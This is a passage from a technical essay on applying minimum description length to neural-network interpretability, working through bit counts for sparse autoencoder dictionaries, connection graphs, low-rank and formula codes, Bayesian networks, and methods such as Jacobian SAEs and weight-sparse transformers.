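Bricken, Batson and colleagues had counted both parts a year earlier, in the note "Features as the Simplest Factorization" in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. Methods for finding features require the researcher to choose how many to look for, and the team had no good way to tell whether they had found all the features or split some of them into pieces. They suggested that the features might be whatever gives the simplest factorization of the activations. If the activations A are the product of a sparse code S and a dictionary D, one can look for the dictionary size that minimizes the total information in S and D. To measure the information in each matrix, they sorted its entries into a histogram with 100 bins and added up the ideal code lengths of all the entries.

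They tested this on synthetic data with a known number of factors. Each data point was a sparse vector randomly projected into 32 dimensions, and the task was to recover the original factors. They varied the dictionary size and the strength of the sparsity penalty, then plotted each solution's reconstruction error against its total information. Solutions with the correct dictionary size had the best combinations of error and information, and their directions matched the true ones most closely.

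This is probably because L0 stops falling there. Until the dictionary has an entry for every factor, a new entry can replace several active ones. After that, further entries only make the description longer. Anthropic's researchers wrote that a similar bounce in real data would be significant evidence that there are "real features". They also asked readers to treat all the results in these updates like preliminary experiments a colleague mentions at a lab meeting. Real activations may have no fixed number of factors, in which case L0 might decline smoothly and any minimum would reflect the amount of data.

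Ayonrinde and colleagues looked for a minimum using MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. They trained SAEs on the images rather than on a network's activations, and chose combinations of dictionary size and L0 that all reached a mean squared error of about 0.0150 on test images. Most of the SAEs trained for more than 1,000 passes through the data, until the error stopped improving, but some stopped early when they began to overfit. Rounding the feature activations changed the error by around 0.0001, about as much as it already varied between SAEs.

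For narrow SAEs with a high L0, description length grew in proportion to L0, which suggests that it consisted mostly of the bits for the active features' values. The features of these SAEs looked like small fragments that could belong to many digits or, in the densest SAEs, like the diffuse patterns that principal component analysis finds. Wide SAEs with a low L0 had long descriptions because identifying the active features took many bits, and their features resembled whole digits from the data set. An SAE between these extremes had the shortest description. Its features looked like pen strokes, which are longer than the fragments but can still appear in several different digits.

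This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting and nothing in the procedure specified them. The minimum also appeared without a dictionary term, so on this data the decline in L0 must have become too slow to offset the longer indices. But the evidence comes from one simple data set at one tolerance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues judged the features by looking at a sample of them.

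Leaving the dictionary out of the description length also matters more for MNIST than for a dataset of a billion tokens, because MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Each image has 784 pixels, so at eight bits per number a dictionary entry takes 6,272 bits, and every 1,000 entries add about 105 bits per image. Including these bits would favour smaller dictionaries and might move the minimum towards the fragments.

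Ayonrinde and colleagues mention that a rise in the number of dead features, which are never active, may also indicate that a dictionary has become too large. This number starts to rise once SAEs reach a certain width. In the MNIST experiment, that was about the width at which the description length started to increase. They didn't test the connection systematically and warn that it may depend on the data set. If it held more generally, it would be useful, because counting dead features is much easier than comparing description lengths.

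The GPT-2 figures can't replace such an experiment for language models, because they cover only one SAE and two extremes. Finding a minimum would require training many SAEs of different sizes to the same error, which Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge may take a lot of computation. They suggest adding the entropy of the feature activations to the training objective instead, so that one could search for a short description in a single training run. The optimal block sizes that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv3 come from shallow minima on a coarse grid, and they consider only the direction of the effect reliable. A search for the best dictionary size in a language model could easily have the same problem.

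Some work on dictionary learning includes a penalty for each dictionary entry in the training objective. In *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025), the penalty for an entry is the largest absolute value that its coefficient takes on any input, so an entry that no input uses adds nothing. The paper interprets the sum of these penalties as the description length of the model, and the reconstruction error and the L1 norm of the coefficients as the description length of the data. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) interprets the same objective as the sum of three code lengths, for the error, the coefficients and the introduction of new entries.

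Like a dictionary term, the new penalty counts each entry once, while the L1 norm grows with the number of inputs, so the penalty on an entry matters less in a large data set. But it only roughly approximates a count of bits. An entry whose largest coefficient is 0.01 adds a hundredth as much to the penalty as one whose largest coefficient is 1, although describing its direction takes just as many bits.

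### The exchange about *Sparsify*

Lee Sharkey, a coauthor of the MNIST paper, had earlier discussed the memorising dictionary in public comments on his research agenda *Sparsify* (2024). *Sparsify* proposes looking for network descriptions that are both accurate and short, and argues that an SAE's sparsity penalty shortens the mathematical description.

A commenter named Erik doubted that SAEs shorten the description of a network in any meaningful sense. An SAE has fewer active features on each input, but more features in total and a higher loss, and it seemed hard to him to describe a network in much less space than its parameters take up. Training a smaller network would also shorten the description, if a higher loss were acceptable. Erik accepted that SAEs might shorten the description of what happens on an individual input, but doubted that any formal version of this claim would capture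 what researchers want. An SAE with enough features can have just one active at a time, "but clearly that's not helpful".

Sharkey replied that the description should cover the network together with a data set. In his view, superposition lets a network do different computations depending on which features are active, so describing the network alone isn't enough. If a dictionary has one feature per data point, the description grows linearly with the data set, whereas a description that reuses regularities needs little extra length for a new input that combines familiar circuits. He also thought that a smaller network that performed equally well would need a description of about the same length for the network and data together, because it would presumably do more of its computation in superposition.

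The GPT-2 figures support the substance of this reply, but linear growth alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of dictionary, because both messages grow linearly. The SAE's message grows by about 1,405 bits for each new token. The memorising dictionary's message grows by 6,181 bits, because each new token also requires a new entry. Erik pointed out later in the discussion that a description listing the active parts for every sample always grows linearly with the size of the data set, unless something compresses the list further.

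Erik's objection about the network's parameters is harder to answer. The version of GPT-2 with 768 activations per layer has about 124 million weights. Sending them all at 32 bits each adds 4 bits per token over a billion tokens, and the text takes at most 15.6 bits per token. A receiver with the weights and the text can compute every activation exactly, for a total of about 20 bits per token. If any description counted, this one would be much shorter than those using the SAE or the memorising dictionary.

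Sharkey thought that a description of the network with its data has to state what happens on each input, for instance which dictionary features each data point activates, so he wouldn't accept the network itself as one. He agreed that SAEs lengthen a description of the network alone. His claim about short descriptions therefore depends on which parts a description may use and on what it means for a part to be active. Erik thought the claim depended mostly on these definitions and wasn't convinced that anyone had even a good intuitive grasp of them. Sharkey said he would like a more formal account but didn't feel well placed to provide it.

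Another commenter proposed defining an explanation as a formal proof about the network's behaviour on a data set, since the length of a proof is easy to measure. Ayonrinde and colleagues cite work of this kind by Chan and others, who found that better understanding of a model led to shorter proofs about its performance.

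## The bits needed to describe connections

Unlike the active features, the connections of a trained network are the same for every input, so the sender transmits the graph of connections only once. The length of that message depends heavily on how the sender encodes the graph.

### Edge lists and matrices

Two neighbouring layers of 1,024 units each have 1,024² = 1,048,576 possible edges between them. The most direct code sends all the weights in a fixed order, with a zero for every absent edge. At eight bits per weight, this takes 1,048,576 × 8 = 8,388,608 bits, whatever the weights are. The receiver can tell which edge a weight belongs to from its place in the message, so positions take no extra bits.

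Now suppose each unit in the second layer has only four inputs, which makes 4,096 edges. The sender can go through these units in order and list the inputs of each. Naming an input takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits and its weight takes 8, so the list takes 4,096 × 18 = 73,728 bits, which is about 114 times shorter than the matrix.

The list uses 18 bits for each edge present and the matrix uses 8 bits for each possible edge, so the list is shorter when fewer than 8/18, or about 44%, of the possible edges are present. This threshold depends on the code. If the list stores both ends of every edge, each edge takes 28 bits and the threshold falls to 29%. If it stores only one end but the weights are 16-bit, the threshold rises to 62%, because the matrix then uses 16 bits instead of 8 for each absent edge.

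Units in a real network rarely all have the same number of inputs, so the code also has to mark where each unit's list ends. For networks with two-valued weights, *Sparsifying Binary Networks* (2022) describes a code that lists the column numbers of the ones in each row and adds a count per row as a delimiter. With 1,024 columns, each count takes 11 bits. The counts would add 11,264 bits in total to the example, and the threshold would still be about 44%.

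### Better codes for the positions

An edge list wastes bits because, like a list of active features, it includes an order that the receiver doesn't need. Specifying four of 1,024 inputs without an order takes 35.4 bits instead of 40, which shortens the whole description by only 6%, to 69,024 bits. A better code matters much more for denser graphs.

At a density of 44%, the list uses 4.4 bits per possible edge for positions alone. A mask, which marks each possible edge as present (one) or absent (zero), needs only one bit per possible edge. A mask followed by the non-zero weights is shorter than the full matrix up to a density of 87.5%. An ideal code for the positions uses H(p) bits per possible edge at density p, where H is the entropy, and together with the weights it stays shorter than the full matrix up to about 99%. This limit disappears if the eight-bit code for the weights no longer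 reserves a value for zero. The 44% threshold therefore applies only to edge lists, and denser graphs can still be compressed with other codes.

A mask uses one bit for every possible connection, which is wasteful when the graph is very sparse. In the 1,024-unit example, the mask alone would take over a million bits, 14 times as many as the edge list. *Lightweight Neural Networks* (2017) also uses at least one bit per weight. It restricts weights to −1, 0 or 1 and gives them Huffman codewords, with one bit for a zero and two for the other values, so a matrix with 90% zeros takes 1.1 bits per weight. For a digit classifier with 1.3 million weights, about 94% of them zero, this reduces the storage from 1,301 kB at eight bits per weight to 172 kB. The entropy of these weights is only about 0.37 bits each (if −1 and 1 are equally common), so a code that handles many weights together could take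 about a third of that space.

A gap code avoids this problem by sending the distance from each non-zero entry to the next. *Towards Interpretable Graph Modeling with Vertex Replacement Grammars* (2019) mentions gap codes as one encoding that suits sparse matrices much better than writing out the matrix. The average gap in the example is 256 entries, and an ideal gap code takes about 9.4 bits per edge without assuming that every unit has four inputs.

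There are about 2^36,256 ways to give each of the 1,024 units four inputs, so specifying which edges exist takes about 36,256 bits. If every placement of the edges is equally likely, no code can do much better. The weights on those edges take another 32,768 bits, so the positions take up more than half of the description, even though the graph has less than 0.4% of its possible edges. *Network reconstruction via the minimum description length principle* (Peixoto, 2024) similarly bases its basic code for positions on the logarithm of the number of graphs with the given number of edges.

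As a network grows, a larger share of its description length goes to the positions of its connections. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, points out that a weight of constant precision takes a constant number of bits, while the address that gives its position takes about log₂ M bits in a network with M non-zero weights. He first removes all units without incoming weights, so the length of an address doesn't depend on the original width of the layers. *Optimal Approximation with Sparsely Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2017) also uses addresses of about log₂ M bits.

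### Graphs with the same number of edges

A sparse graph takes fewer bits to describe if its edges follow a pattern. Peixoto replaces the basic code for positions with one that sorts the nodes into groups and sends the number of edges between each pair of groups. This shortens the total description if the groups save more bits on the edges than it takes to describe the groups.

For instance, suppose the units in each layer fall into 32 groups of 32, and each unit takes its inputs only from the group with the same number. Naming an input then takes 5 bits instead of 10. Assigning the 2,048 units to groups adds 10,240 bits, so the total is 4,096 × 13 + 10,240 = 63,488 bits, compared with 73,728 for the plain list. *Towards Interpretable Graph Modeling with Vertex Replacement Grammars* looks for smaller patterns by repeatedly choosing the replacement rule that compresses the graph most.

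The most regular case is a convolution, in which each unit takes its inputs from the four nearest positions and all units use the same four weights. This graph also has 4,096 edges, but the weights take only 32 bits in total and one short rule gives all the positions. Two graphs with the same number of edges can therefore have description lengths that differ by a factor of several hundred.

The weights can also take more or fewer bits for the same number of edges. Peixoto sorts them into a small number of distinct values and sends the values once, followed by a label for each edge that identifies its value. If the 4,096 weights in the example took only four values, each equally often, they would need about 8,200 bits instead of 32,768.

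Peixoto designed this code to reconstruct an unknown network from observations of its nodes. The usual method adds an L1 penalty on the weights, which removes edges but also shrinks the remaining weights. He demonstrated the problem with data simulated on the social network of a karate club, which has 34 members and 78 edges. With the penalty strength chosen by cross-validation, the L1 method returned 278 edges. A stronger penalty gave 79 edges, nearly all of them correct, but their average weight was only half the true value. A code that counts bits for positions and weights separately can drop an edge without shrinking the others. In further simulations, the results of Peixoto's code came close to those of a method that was given the true distribution of the weights, except with very little data, when his code tended to return a graph with no edges.

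Even a graph with a single edge could have a very long description. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, note that a network could in principle store an entire text corpus in the digits of one weight. Penalising the size of the weights wouldn't prevent this, because a small number can have as many digits as a large one. They instead write every weight as a fraction and count the bits in its sign, numerator and denominator, so 1/10 has a short description, while the smaller weight 0.02234, or 1117/50,000, has a long one. They also count the bits for the number of units, each unit's type, activation function and bias, and the connections.

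Abudy and colleagues tested this code on small recurrent networks that predict the next symbol in six formal languages, such as strings of matched brackets. They started from networks that solved each task perfectly and used a genetic algorithm to change both the connections and the weights. With description length as the penalty, the resulting networks took 113 to 431 bits to describe, and their test loss was at most 2% above the theoretical optimum. With an L1 penalty, they took 366 to 1,629 bits, and their test loss was up to 16% above the optimum.

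The shorter descriptions are expected, since the first penalty minimised exactly this length. But the L1 networks' descriptions also grew longer when only the weights and biases could change. For strings of some number of a's followed by equally many b's, the L1 network took 217 bits to describe, compared with 139 for the original, although the algorithm couldn't add any connections. An L1 penalty favours weights close to zero, which are often not the weights with the shortest fractions. The code's main drawback is that its length changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly.

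### Dense matrices with short descriptions

A dense matrix can also have a shorter description than a sparse one. Suppose that the 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix W has rank 4, which means that it is the product of a 1,024 × 4 matrix and a 4 × 1,024 matrix. Nearly all its million entries may be non-zero, but the sender only needs to transmit the two factors. They contain 8,192 numbers and take 8,192 × 8 = 65,536 bits. This is less than the 73,728 bits for the sparse edge list, and still less than the 69,024 bits for the same edges without an order. (The eight-bit precision here applies to the factors. The receiver computes the entries of W from them.)

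The margin is small enough that raising the matrix's rank by one, or removing one input per unit from the list, would reverse which code is shorter. A matrix of rank r takes 16r bits per unit, and a list with k inputs per unit takes 18k. A rank-5 matrix would take 81,920 bits, more than the list with four inputs per unit, and a list with three inputs per unit would take 55,296, fewer than the rank-4 matrix.

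Each code is inefficient for the matrices that the other describes in few bits. For example, the identity matrix, which connects each unit only to its counterpart in the next layer, has 1,024 edges and takes 18,432 bits as a list of edges. But its rank is 1,024, so describing it as two factors would take 16.8 million bits, twice as many as the full matrix.

Whether the rank-4 matrix counts as sparse also depends on which units the graph includes. If we insert four linear units between the two layers, each connected to every unit on both sides, the same map has 8,192 edges instead of about a million. The number of bits stays the same, because we encode the same weights in both cases, namely the entries of the two factors.

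*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) also uses low-rank pieces, splitting each weight matrix of a small trained language model into a sum of rank-one pieces. It allows more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, each piece takes 2,048 numbers, or 16,384 bits at eight bits per number, so more than 512 pieces take more bits than the matrix itself. Such a description can only be short if it counts just the few pieces that matter on a given input.

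Some dense matrices have high rank and still follow a short rule. One example is the Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1. An entry is 1 if its row and column numbers, written in binary, both have a one in an even number of places, and −1 if that number is odd. The matrix has no zeros, and its 1,024 rows are all perpendicular to one another, so its rank is 1,024. An edge list and a low-rank code would therefore both take more bits than the full matrix. But the rule fits in a 25-character Python expression, which takes 200 bits to send to a receiver who has Python.

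| Connections between two layers of 1,024 units | Non-zero weights | Code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | up to 1,048,576 | every weight in order | 8,388,608 |
| Four inputs per unit, no pattern | 4,096 | edge list | 73,728 |
| Four inputs per unit, no pattern | 4,096 | edges without an order | 69,024 |
| Rank 4 | up to 1,048,576 | two factors | 65,536 |
| Four inputs per unit, within 32 groups | 4,096 | groups and edge list | 63,488 |
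| Hadamard matrix | 1,048,576 | formula | 200 |

*Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997) measures a network's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it, and argues that other measures of simplicity are less powerful and less general. In practice, as with MDL in general, researchers have searched narrower families of rules rather than all possible programs.

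In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber generated the weights of fully connected recurrent networks from a few cosine waves, as image compression does with pixels. They tried bit strings from shortest to longest until one produced a network that solved the task. In one task, the network had to remember a signal at the start of a corridor and turn the right way at the end. A network with seven neurons and 77 weights took 19 bits to describe and worked for corridors of 5, 50 and 1,000 steps. One with four neurons and 32 weights took 21 bits and worked only for the shortest corridor. (By the paper's formula, the descriptions should take 21 and 23 bits, because the numbers of coefficients, 10 and 11, don't fit into three bits, but the larger network's description is still shorter.) The network with more than twice as many connections had the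 shorter description and generalised better, though this is a single comparison on a very simple task.

Musat proves that few weights and few bits do coincide for looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, when they have unlimited memory and weights of constant precision. If the shortest program for a function has K bits, the smallest weight norm of any such network that computes it approaches K/log₂ K, in suitable units, as K grows. In the relevant constructions, this norm is essentially the number of non-zero weights. The proof converts a network into a program by listing its non-zero weights, and converts a program into a network by storing the program in the pattern of zeros and non-zeros of a weight matrix, which a small circuit reads one entry at a time.

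This is consistent with the example of the Hadamard matrix. A looped network could run the 25-character formula with a modest number of weights, instead of storing a million, but it would be a different network that computes the same function. A description of the looped circuit wouldn't describe how the original network works. The theorem is also about the best possible network for each function, and Musat doesn't claim that training finds it.

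### Wiring against components

A description can also treat a network as a small number of larger parts. Gauderis and colleagues represent a network as a diagram of boxes, which compute something, and wires, which carry lists of numbers between them. A box can be a single neuron, a whole layer or anything in between. They define the representation cost as

L(wiring) + L(contents of box 1) + L(contents of box 2) + …

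The first term counts the bits for the diagram, and the others count those for the function inside each box, such as its weights. Together, these terms measure only the structure of the network. Gauderis and colleagues add a separate term for how difficult the contents are to explain to a person, which helps decide whether a shorter structure also makes a better explanation.

Splitting boxes adds to the wiring, but Gauderis and colleagues expect it to stay manageable even in large networks. They cite a result that any efficiently computable function can be built from simple functions that each depend on only a few variables, and that the number of simple functions needed grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. This rules out exponential growth, but a polynomial number of boxes can still be far too many for a short description.

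One example is a small linear classifier that takes 64 input features and produces four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Describing each parameter takes 8 bits, and describing each box or wire takes 16. The simplest diagram of the classifier has one input wire, one output wire and one box, which contains a dense 4 × 64 matrix. These three elements take 48 bits and the matrix's 256 parameters take 2,048, for a total of 2,096 bits.

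The second diagram divides the inputs among three wires with 8, 24 and 32 features. The first two wires lead into a shared box that reduces their 32 features to four numbers. An animal box turns these four numbers into the two animal scores. A colour box computes the colour scores from the same four numbers and the remaining 32 features. The three matrices have 4 × 32, 2 × 4 and 2 × 36 entries, or 208 in total. Describing the three boxes and seven wires takes 160 bits and the matrix entries take 1,664, for a total of 1,824 bits.

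In the third diagram, the colour box no longer receives the four shared numbers, and its matrix shrinks to 2 × 32. This removes one wire and eight parameters, so describing the diagram takes 144 + 1,600 = 1,744 bits. The animal and colour scores now come from separate parts of the graph.

Gauderis and colleagues call this encoding naive and consider the order of the three totals more important than the numbers. But the order depends on the number of bits per box or wire. If this number is x, the three diagrams take 3x + 2,048, 10x + 1,664 and 9x + 1,600 bits. The third is shorter than the second for any x, because it has fewer elements and fewer parameters. But the first, the dense map, is shorter than the second if x is above 55, and shorter than both if x is above about 75.

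| Diagram | Boxes and wires | Parameters | Bits at 16 per box or wire | Bits at 80 per box or wire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dense map | 3 | 256 | 2,096 | 2,288 |
| Shared box feeds both scores | 10 | 208 | 1,824 | 2,464 |
| Colour box cut off from shared box | 9 | 200 | 1,744 | 2,320 |

Less precise parameters lower the threshold of 75 bits, which seems high for such a small diagram because naming both ends of a wire takes only a few bits. The third diagram has 56 fewer parameters than the dense map but six more boxes and wires in total, so it is shorter only if a box or wire takes fewer bits than about 9.3 parameters. If each parameter took one bit and each box or wire still took 16, the dense map would be the shortest of the three.

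The total also depends on how the contents are encoded. In the third diagram, the animal scores depend on only 32 of the 64 inputs, and the colour scores depend on only the other 32. If the dense map computes the same function, half of its 256 entries must be zero, and the naive encoding uses 1,024 bits for these zeros. With a mask for the non-zero entries, the single box takes 48 + 256 + 1,024 = 1,328 bits, fewer than any of the three diagrams took in the original comparison.

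The third diagram can also be shortened by merging the shared box and the animal box into a single 2 × 32 matrix, since all its boxes are linear. This leaves two boxes, five wires and 128 parameters, which take 112 + 1,024 = 1,136 bits. The separated graph is then the shortest again, but it is only 192 bits shorter than a single box. Merging also removes the four intermediate numbers, which a researcher would want to keep if the network actually computes them.

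## Describing units and connections in one code

A single message can describe both the active units and the connections between them. A receiver who knows which units are active in one layer, and how they connect to the next, can predict much of the next layer's activity. The sender then only has to correct the prediction where it is wrong, which may take far fewer bits than describing that layer from scratch. The sender describes the connections only once and uses them to shorten the description of every input.

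For two layers, the length of the whole message is

L(graph) + Σₓ [L(first-layer units on x) + L(corrections on x)],

where the sum runs over all inputs x. This is a two-part code with the graph, including its weights, as the hypothesis. In a deeper network, each further layer adds its own graph and corrections. If the units are SAE features, the sender also has to transmit each layer's dictionary once.

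A network's later activations follow exactly from its earlier ones, but the receiver still needs corrections because it has only rounded weights and activations, and lacks the activations of first-layer units that the sender left out because they were barely active. A sparse graph also omits weak connections, and the corrections have to make up for their effects. Removing connections therefore shortens the description of the graph but usually lengthens the corrections.

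### A precedent in statistics

*Learning Bayesian Belief Networks* (Lam and Bacchus, 1994) uses a code of this form to learn Bayesian networks from data. The nodes of a Bayesian network are variables, such as a patient's diseases and symptoms. Each variable has arrows leading into it from its parents, and a table gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of the parents' values. The task is to infer the arrows from N records that each list a value for every variable. *A Construction of Bayesian Networks from Databases Based on an MDL Principle* (Suzuki, 1993) applies the same principle to relational databases.

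Lam and Bacchus describe the code in a companion paper, *Using Causal Information and Local Measures to Learn Bayesian Networks* (1993). For each variable in a network of n variables, the sender lists its k parents, which takes k·log₂ n bits, and then the entries of its conditional probability table, at d bits each. For example, a variable with four values and two three-valued parents needs 3 × 3 × (4 − 1) = 27 entries, because the last probability in each row follows from the others. The records take fewer bits when the network's probabilities are closer to the true ones.

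Lam and Bacchus show that the total is a sum with one part for each variable,

k·log₂ n + d · (number of table entries) − N·W,

plus a term that is the same for every graph. W is the mutual information between the variable and its parents, or the number of bits per record that knowing the parents saves. An arrow is worth including if N times the information it adds exceeds the bits for the arrow and the larger table.

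In a Bayesian network of 1,024 two-valued variables with eight-bit table entries, adding a fifth parent to a variable takes 138 bits: 10 to name the parent and 128 for the 16 new table entries. If the parent saves 0.01 bits per record, the saving offsets those bits after 13,800 records. A tenth parent with the same saving would need about 410,600 records, because it adds 512 entries. Each new parent doubles the table, whereas a new connection in a neural network adds only one weight, so the code penalizes dense connections much more strongly in Bayesian networks.

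Lam and Bacchus considered a highly connected network potentially less useful even if it was more accurate, because it takes more storage and computation and its causal relationships are harder for people to understand. They also noted that a designer can build such preferences into the code, for instance by assigning longer descriptions to networks in which a variable has more than five parents.

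If the records come from a sparse network, the network with the shortest description under this code should stay sparse however many records there are. An arrow with no real influence will still seem to save some bits, because the tables are fitted to the same records. But by the usual large-sample approximation, the apparent saving is only about 0.7 bits per added table entry over the whole data set, and each entry takes d bits to send. In a trained neural network, however, most small weights have some real effect on later activations, so with enough records each of them may save more bits than it takes to send.

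### When connections repay their cost

In the example with two layers of 1,024 units, suppose that 16 units in each layer are active on any input. Naming a unit takes 10 bits and encoding its value takes 6, so each active unit takes 16 bits and each layer takes 256 bits. Without a graph, the sender needs 512 bits per input.

The sparse graph, with four inputs per unit, takes 73,728 bits as an edge list, and the dense one takes 8,388,608. Suppose that the corrections take 56 bits per input with the sparse graph and 46 with the dense one. (These two numbers, like the number of active units, are invented for illustration.) For N inputs, the three messages take

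- 512·N bits without a graph,
- 73,728 + 312·N bits with the sparse graph, and
- 8,388,608 + 302·N bits with the dense graph.

The sparse graph takes 73,728 bits to describe and saves 200 bits per input, so it shortens the total message after about 369 inputs. The dense graph takes 8,388,608 bits to describe and saves 210 bits per input, so it shortens the message only after about 40,000 inputs, when the message with the sparse graph is still much shorter. The dense graph gives the shorter message of the two after (8,388,608 − 73,728)/10, or about 831,000 inputs.

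| Inputs | No graph, bits per input | Sparse graph, bits per input | Dense graph, bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 512 | 1,049 | 84,188 |
| 10,000 | 512 | 319 | 1,141 |
| 1 million | 512 | 312.1 | 310.4 |
| 1 billion | 512 | 312.0 | 302.0 |

The figure of 831,000 depends mostly on the invented difference of 10 bits between the corrections. If the dense graph saved only one bit more per input than the sparse graph, it would need 8.3 million inputs to overtake the sparse graph. The precision of the weights matters less. The dense graph overtakes the sparse one after about 1.04 million inputs if each weight takes ½ · log₂ N bits, the rule that Fel and colleagues use for dictionaries.

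These numbers are small for a language model, where every token counts as an input. Over a billion tokens, the dense graph adds less than 0.01 bits per token. Each entry in the edge list takes 18 bits, so including it shortens the total code if it saves more than 18 billionths of a bit per token on average. A code for a large data set therefore favours sparse graphs only if the omitted connections have almost no effect on the activations or the code adds bits for connections on every input.

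### Connections to follow on one input

To understand why certain second-layer units are active on a particular input, a reader only needs to trace the connections between active units. In the sparse graph, the 16 active second-layer units have four inputs each, so there are at most 64 connections to trace. In the dense graph, each active second-layer unit is connected to all 16 active first-layer units, for a total of 256 connections. This fourfold difference doesn't depend on the size of the data set.

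The sparse graph will often have fewer than 64 connections between active units, because some of the four inputs to an active unit may be inactive. If activity were independent of the graph, only about one of the 64 connections into active units would start at an active unit, but then the graph wouldn't help predict the second layer.

We could include this in the code by adding c bits for every connection a reader must follow on an input. On a large data set, sending the graph once adds almost nothing to the description of each input, so the sparse graph takes up to 312 + 64c bits per input and the dense one takes 302 + 256c. The sparse graph gives the shorter description if c is above about 0.05 bits. But if c is above about 3.1 bits and all 64 connections are in use, describing the two layers separately, with no graph, is shorter.

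Sending the connections again for each input would take more bits than that. Each connection takes 4 bits to pick one of the 16 active first-layer units and 8 bits for the weight, so 64 connections take 768 bits and save only 200. A receiver who already has the graph doesn't need them again anyway. So c represents a reader's effort in tracing connections, and coding theory doesn't determine how many bits to assign to that effort.

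### Looking for sparse connections in trained networks

*The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to find units with few connections between them. It describes each layer of a trained network by a new set of directions, chosen so that directions in neighbouring layers interact as little as possible. Because the method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, it needs no large dictionary. It doesn't make the activations sparse.

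The method works backwards from the last layer. It first finds a layer's principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the activations vary along them. It drops those with almost no variation and rescales the rest to equal variance. For every input, it then computes the layer's Jacobian, a table of slopes showing how much each direction of the next layer changes for a small change in each direction of this one. A standard matrix decomposition of all these tables together gives the new directions, and the method drops those with almost no effect on the next layer. The strength of an edge is its typical influence over the whole data set, so all inputs share one fixed graph, as in the joint code.

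To measure sparsity, Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues removed as many of the weakest edges as they could without making the network much worse. For five small classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs, the new directions always needed fewer edges than the baseline, principal components. In one classifier, 25 edges between each pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original, though the original classifiers were only 47–48% accurate. They also tested five transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to add numbers modulo 113. The new directions needed fewer edges than the baseline across the attention layer, which moves information between tokens, in all five transformers, but across the fully connected part, known as the MLP, in only three.

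The method didn't work well on language models. With either set of directions, 80–95% of the interactions in the smallest version of GPT-2 could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1, which the paper describes as a relatively large increase. The new directions allowed slightly more removals, but the results were noisy, and the directions were no easier to interpret than principal components.

Removing 80–95% of the edges between two layers of 768 directions would still leave between 29,000 and 118,000 edges. Listing them would take 0.5 to 2.1 million bits, compared with 4.7 million for the full matrix at eight bits per weight. A sparse graph can therefore have a much shorter description than the dense matrix and still be far too large to read.

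In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) looked for sparse activations and sparse connections together. They trained two SAEs at once, one on the input of an MLP and one on its output, and each kept only the 32 largest feature activations on a token. The training objective combined the two reconstruction errors with a penalty on the absolute values of the slopes from input features to output features. With 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion slopes per token, but only those between active features can differ from zero, which leaves at most 32 × 32 = 1,024. This made the penalty feasible to compute, and training the pair took only about twice as long as training a single ordinary SAE.

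The experiments used three Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. The slopes between active features are never exactly zero, so Farnik and colleagues counted those above small thresholds such as 0.01. The penalty greatly reduced this number. At a moderate strength, it only slightly reduced how well the reconstructions preserved the language model's predictions, and the features scored about as well as those of ordinary SAEs on an automated test of how easy they are to explain. Stronger penalties mainly damaged the SAE on the output side.

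The penalty reduced the total of the slopes but left the largest ones roughly the same, so most of its effect was real sparsity rather than a shrinking of every slope. The slopes were also sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, and the penalty made more difference in the trained ones. This suggests that the method picks up structure that the models learned in training, although a sparse basis for a trained MLP need not be the one that later layers use.

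A slope describes only small changes, so a slope of zero doesn't prove that a connection is absent. In a test on the largest model, Farnik and colleagues lowered the activations of input features by 1, a large change compared with their median of 2.5. For 97.7% of the pairs of input and output features, the output changed by almost exactly the amount the slope predicted. In most of the other pairs, the slope was close to zero but the output changed a lot, typically by dropping to zero. A graph without these connections would miss real effects, and the sender would have to correct for them.

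The slopes also change from token to token because the MLP is non-linear, and sending them for every token wouldn't save any bits. In the SAEs for the smallest Pythia model, which have 32,768 features each, it takes 15 bits to identify an active output feature and 7 to give its value, so describing all 32 takes 32 × (15 + 7) = 704 bits. Identifying one of the 1,024 slopes takes 10 bits and giving its value takes 8, so just 40 slopes would take 720 bits.

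A joint code would instead need a fixed weight for each pair of features, with corrections for the variation. In the largest model Farnik and colleagues studied, the median pair had an average slope of about 0.0007 in absolute value, and the median standard deviation was about 0.0003, so a fixed weight could often be a fair approximation. But half of the pairs in their sample of 10,000 documents were active together on six tokens or fewer, so many of the fixed weights would rarely be useful, at least in a sample of this size.

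### Training a network with few connections

Researchers can also train a network to have few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models for Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero, gradually reducing the number they kept. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also kept only the largest activations at each point in the model, usually a quarter of them.

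A pruning algorithm then searched each model for a circuit, the part of the model that performs a given task. Each of the 20 tasks was a choice between two answers, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. The algorithm removed as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, and it fixed each removed node at its average activation. The nodes were individual neurons, attention channels and points where a component reads from or writes to the model's shared stream of activations. Every non-zero weight between two remaining nodes counted as an edge.

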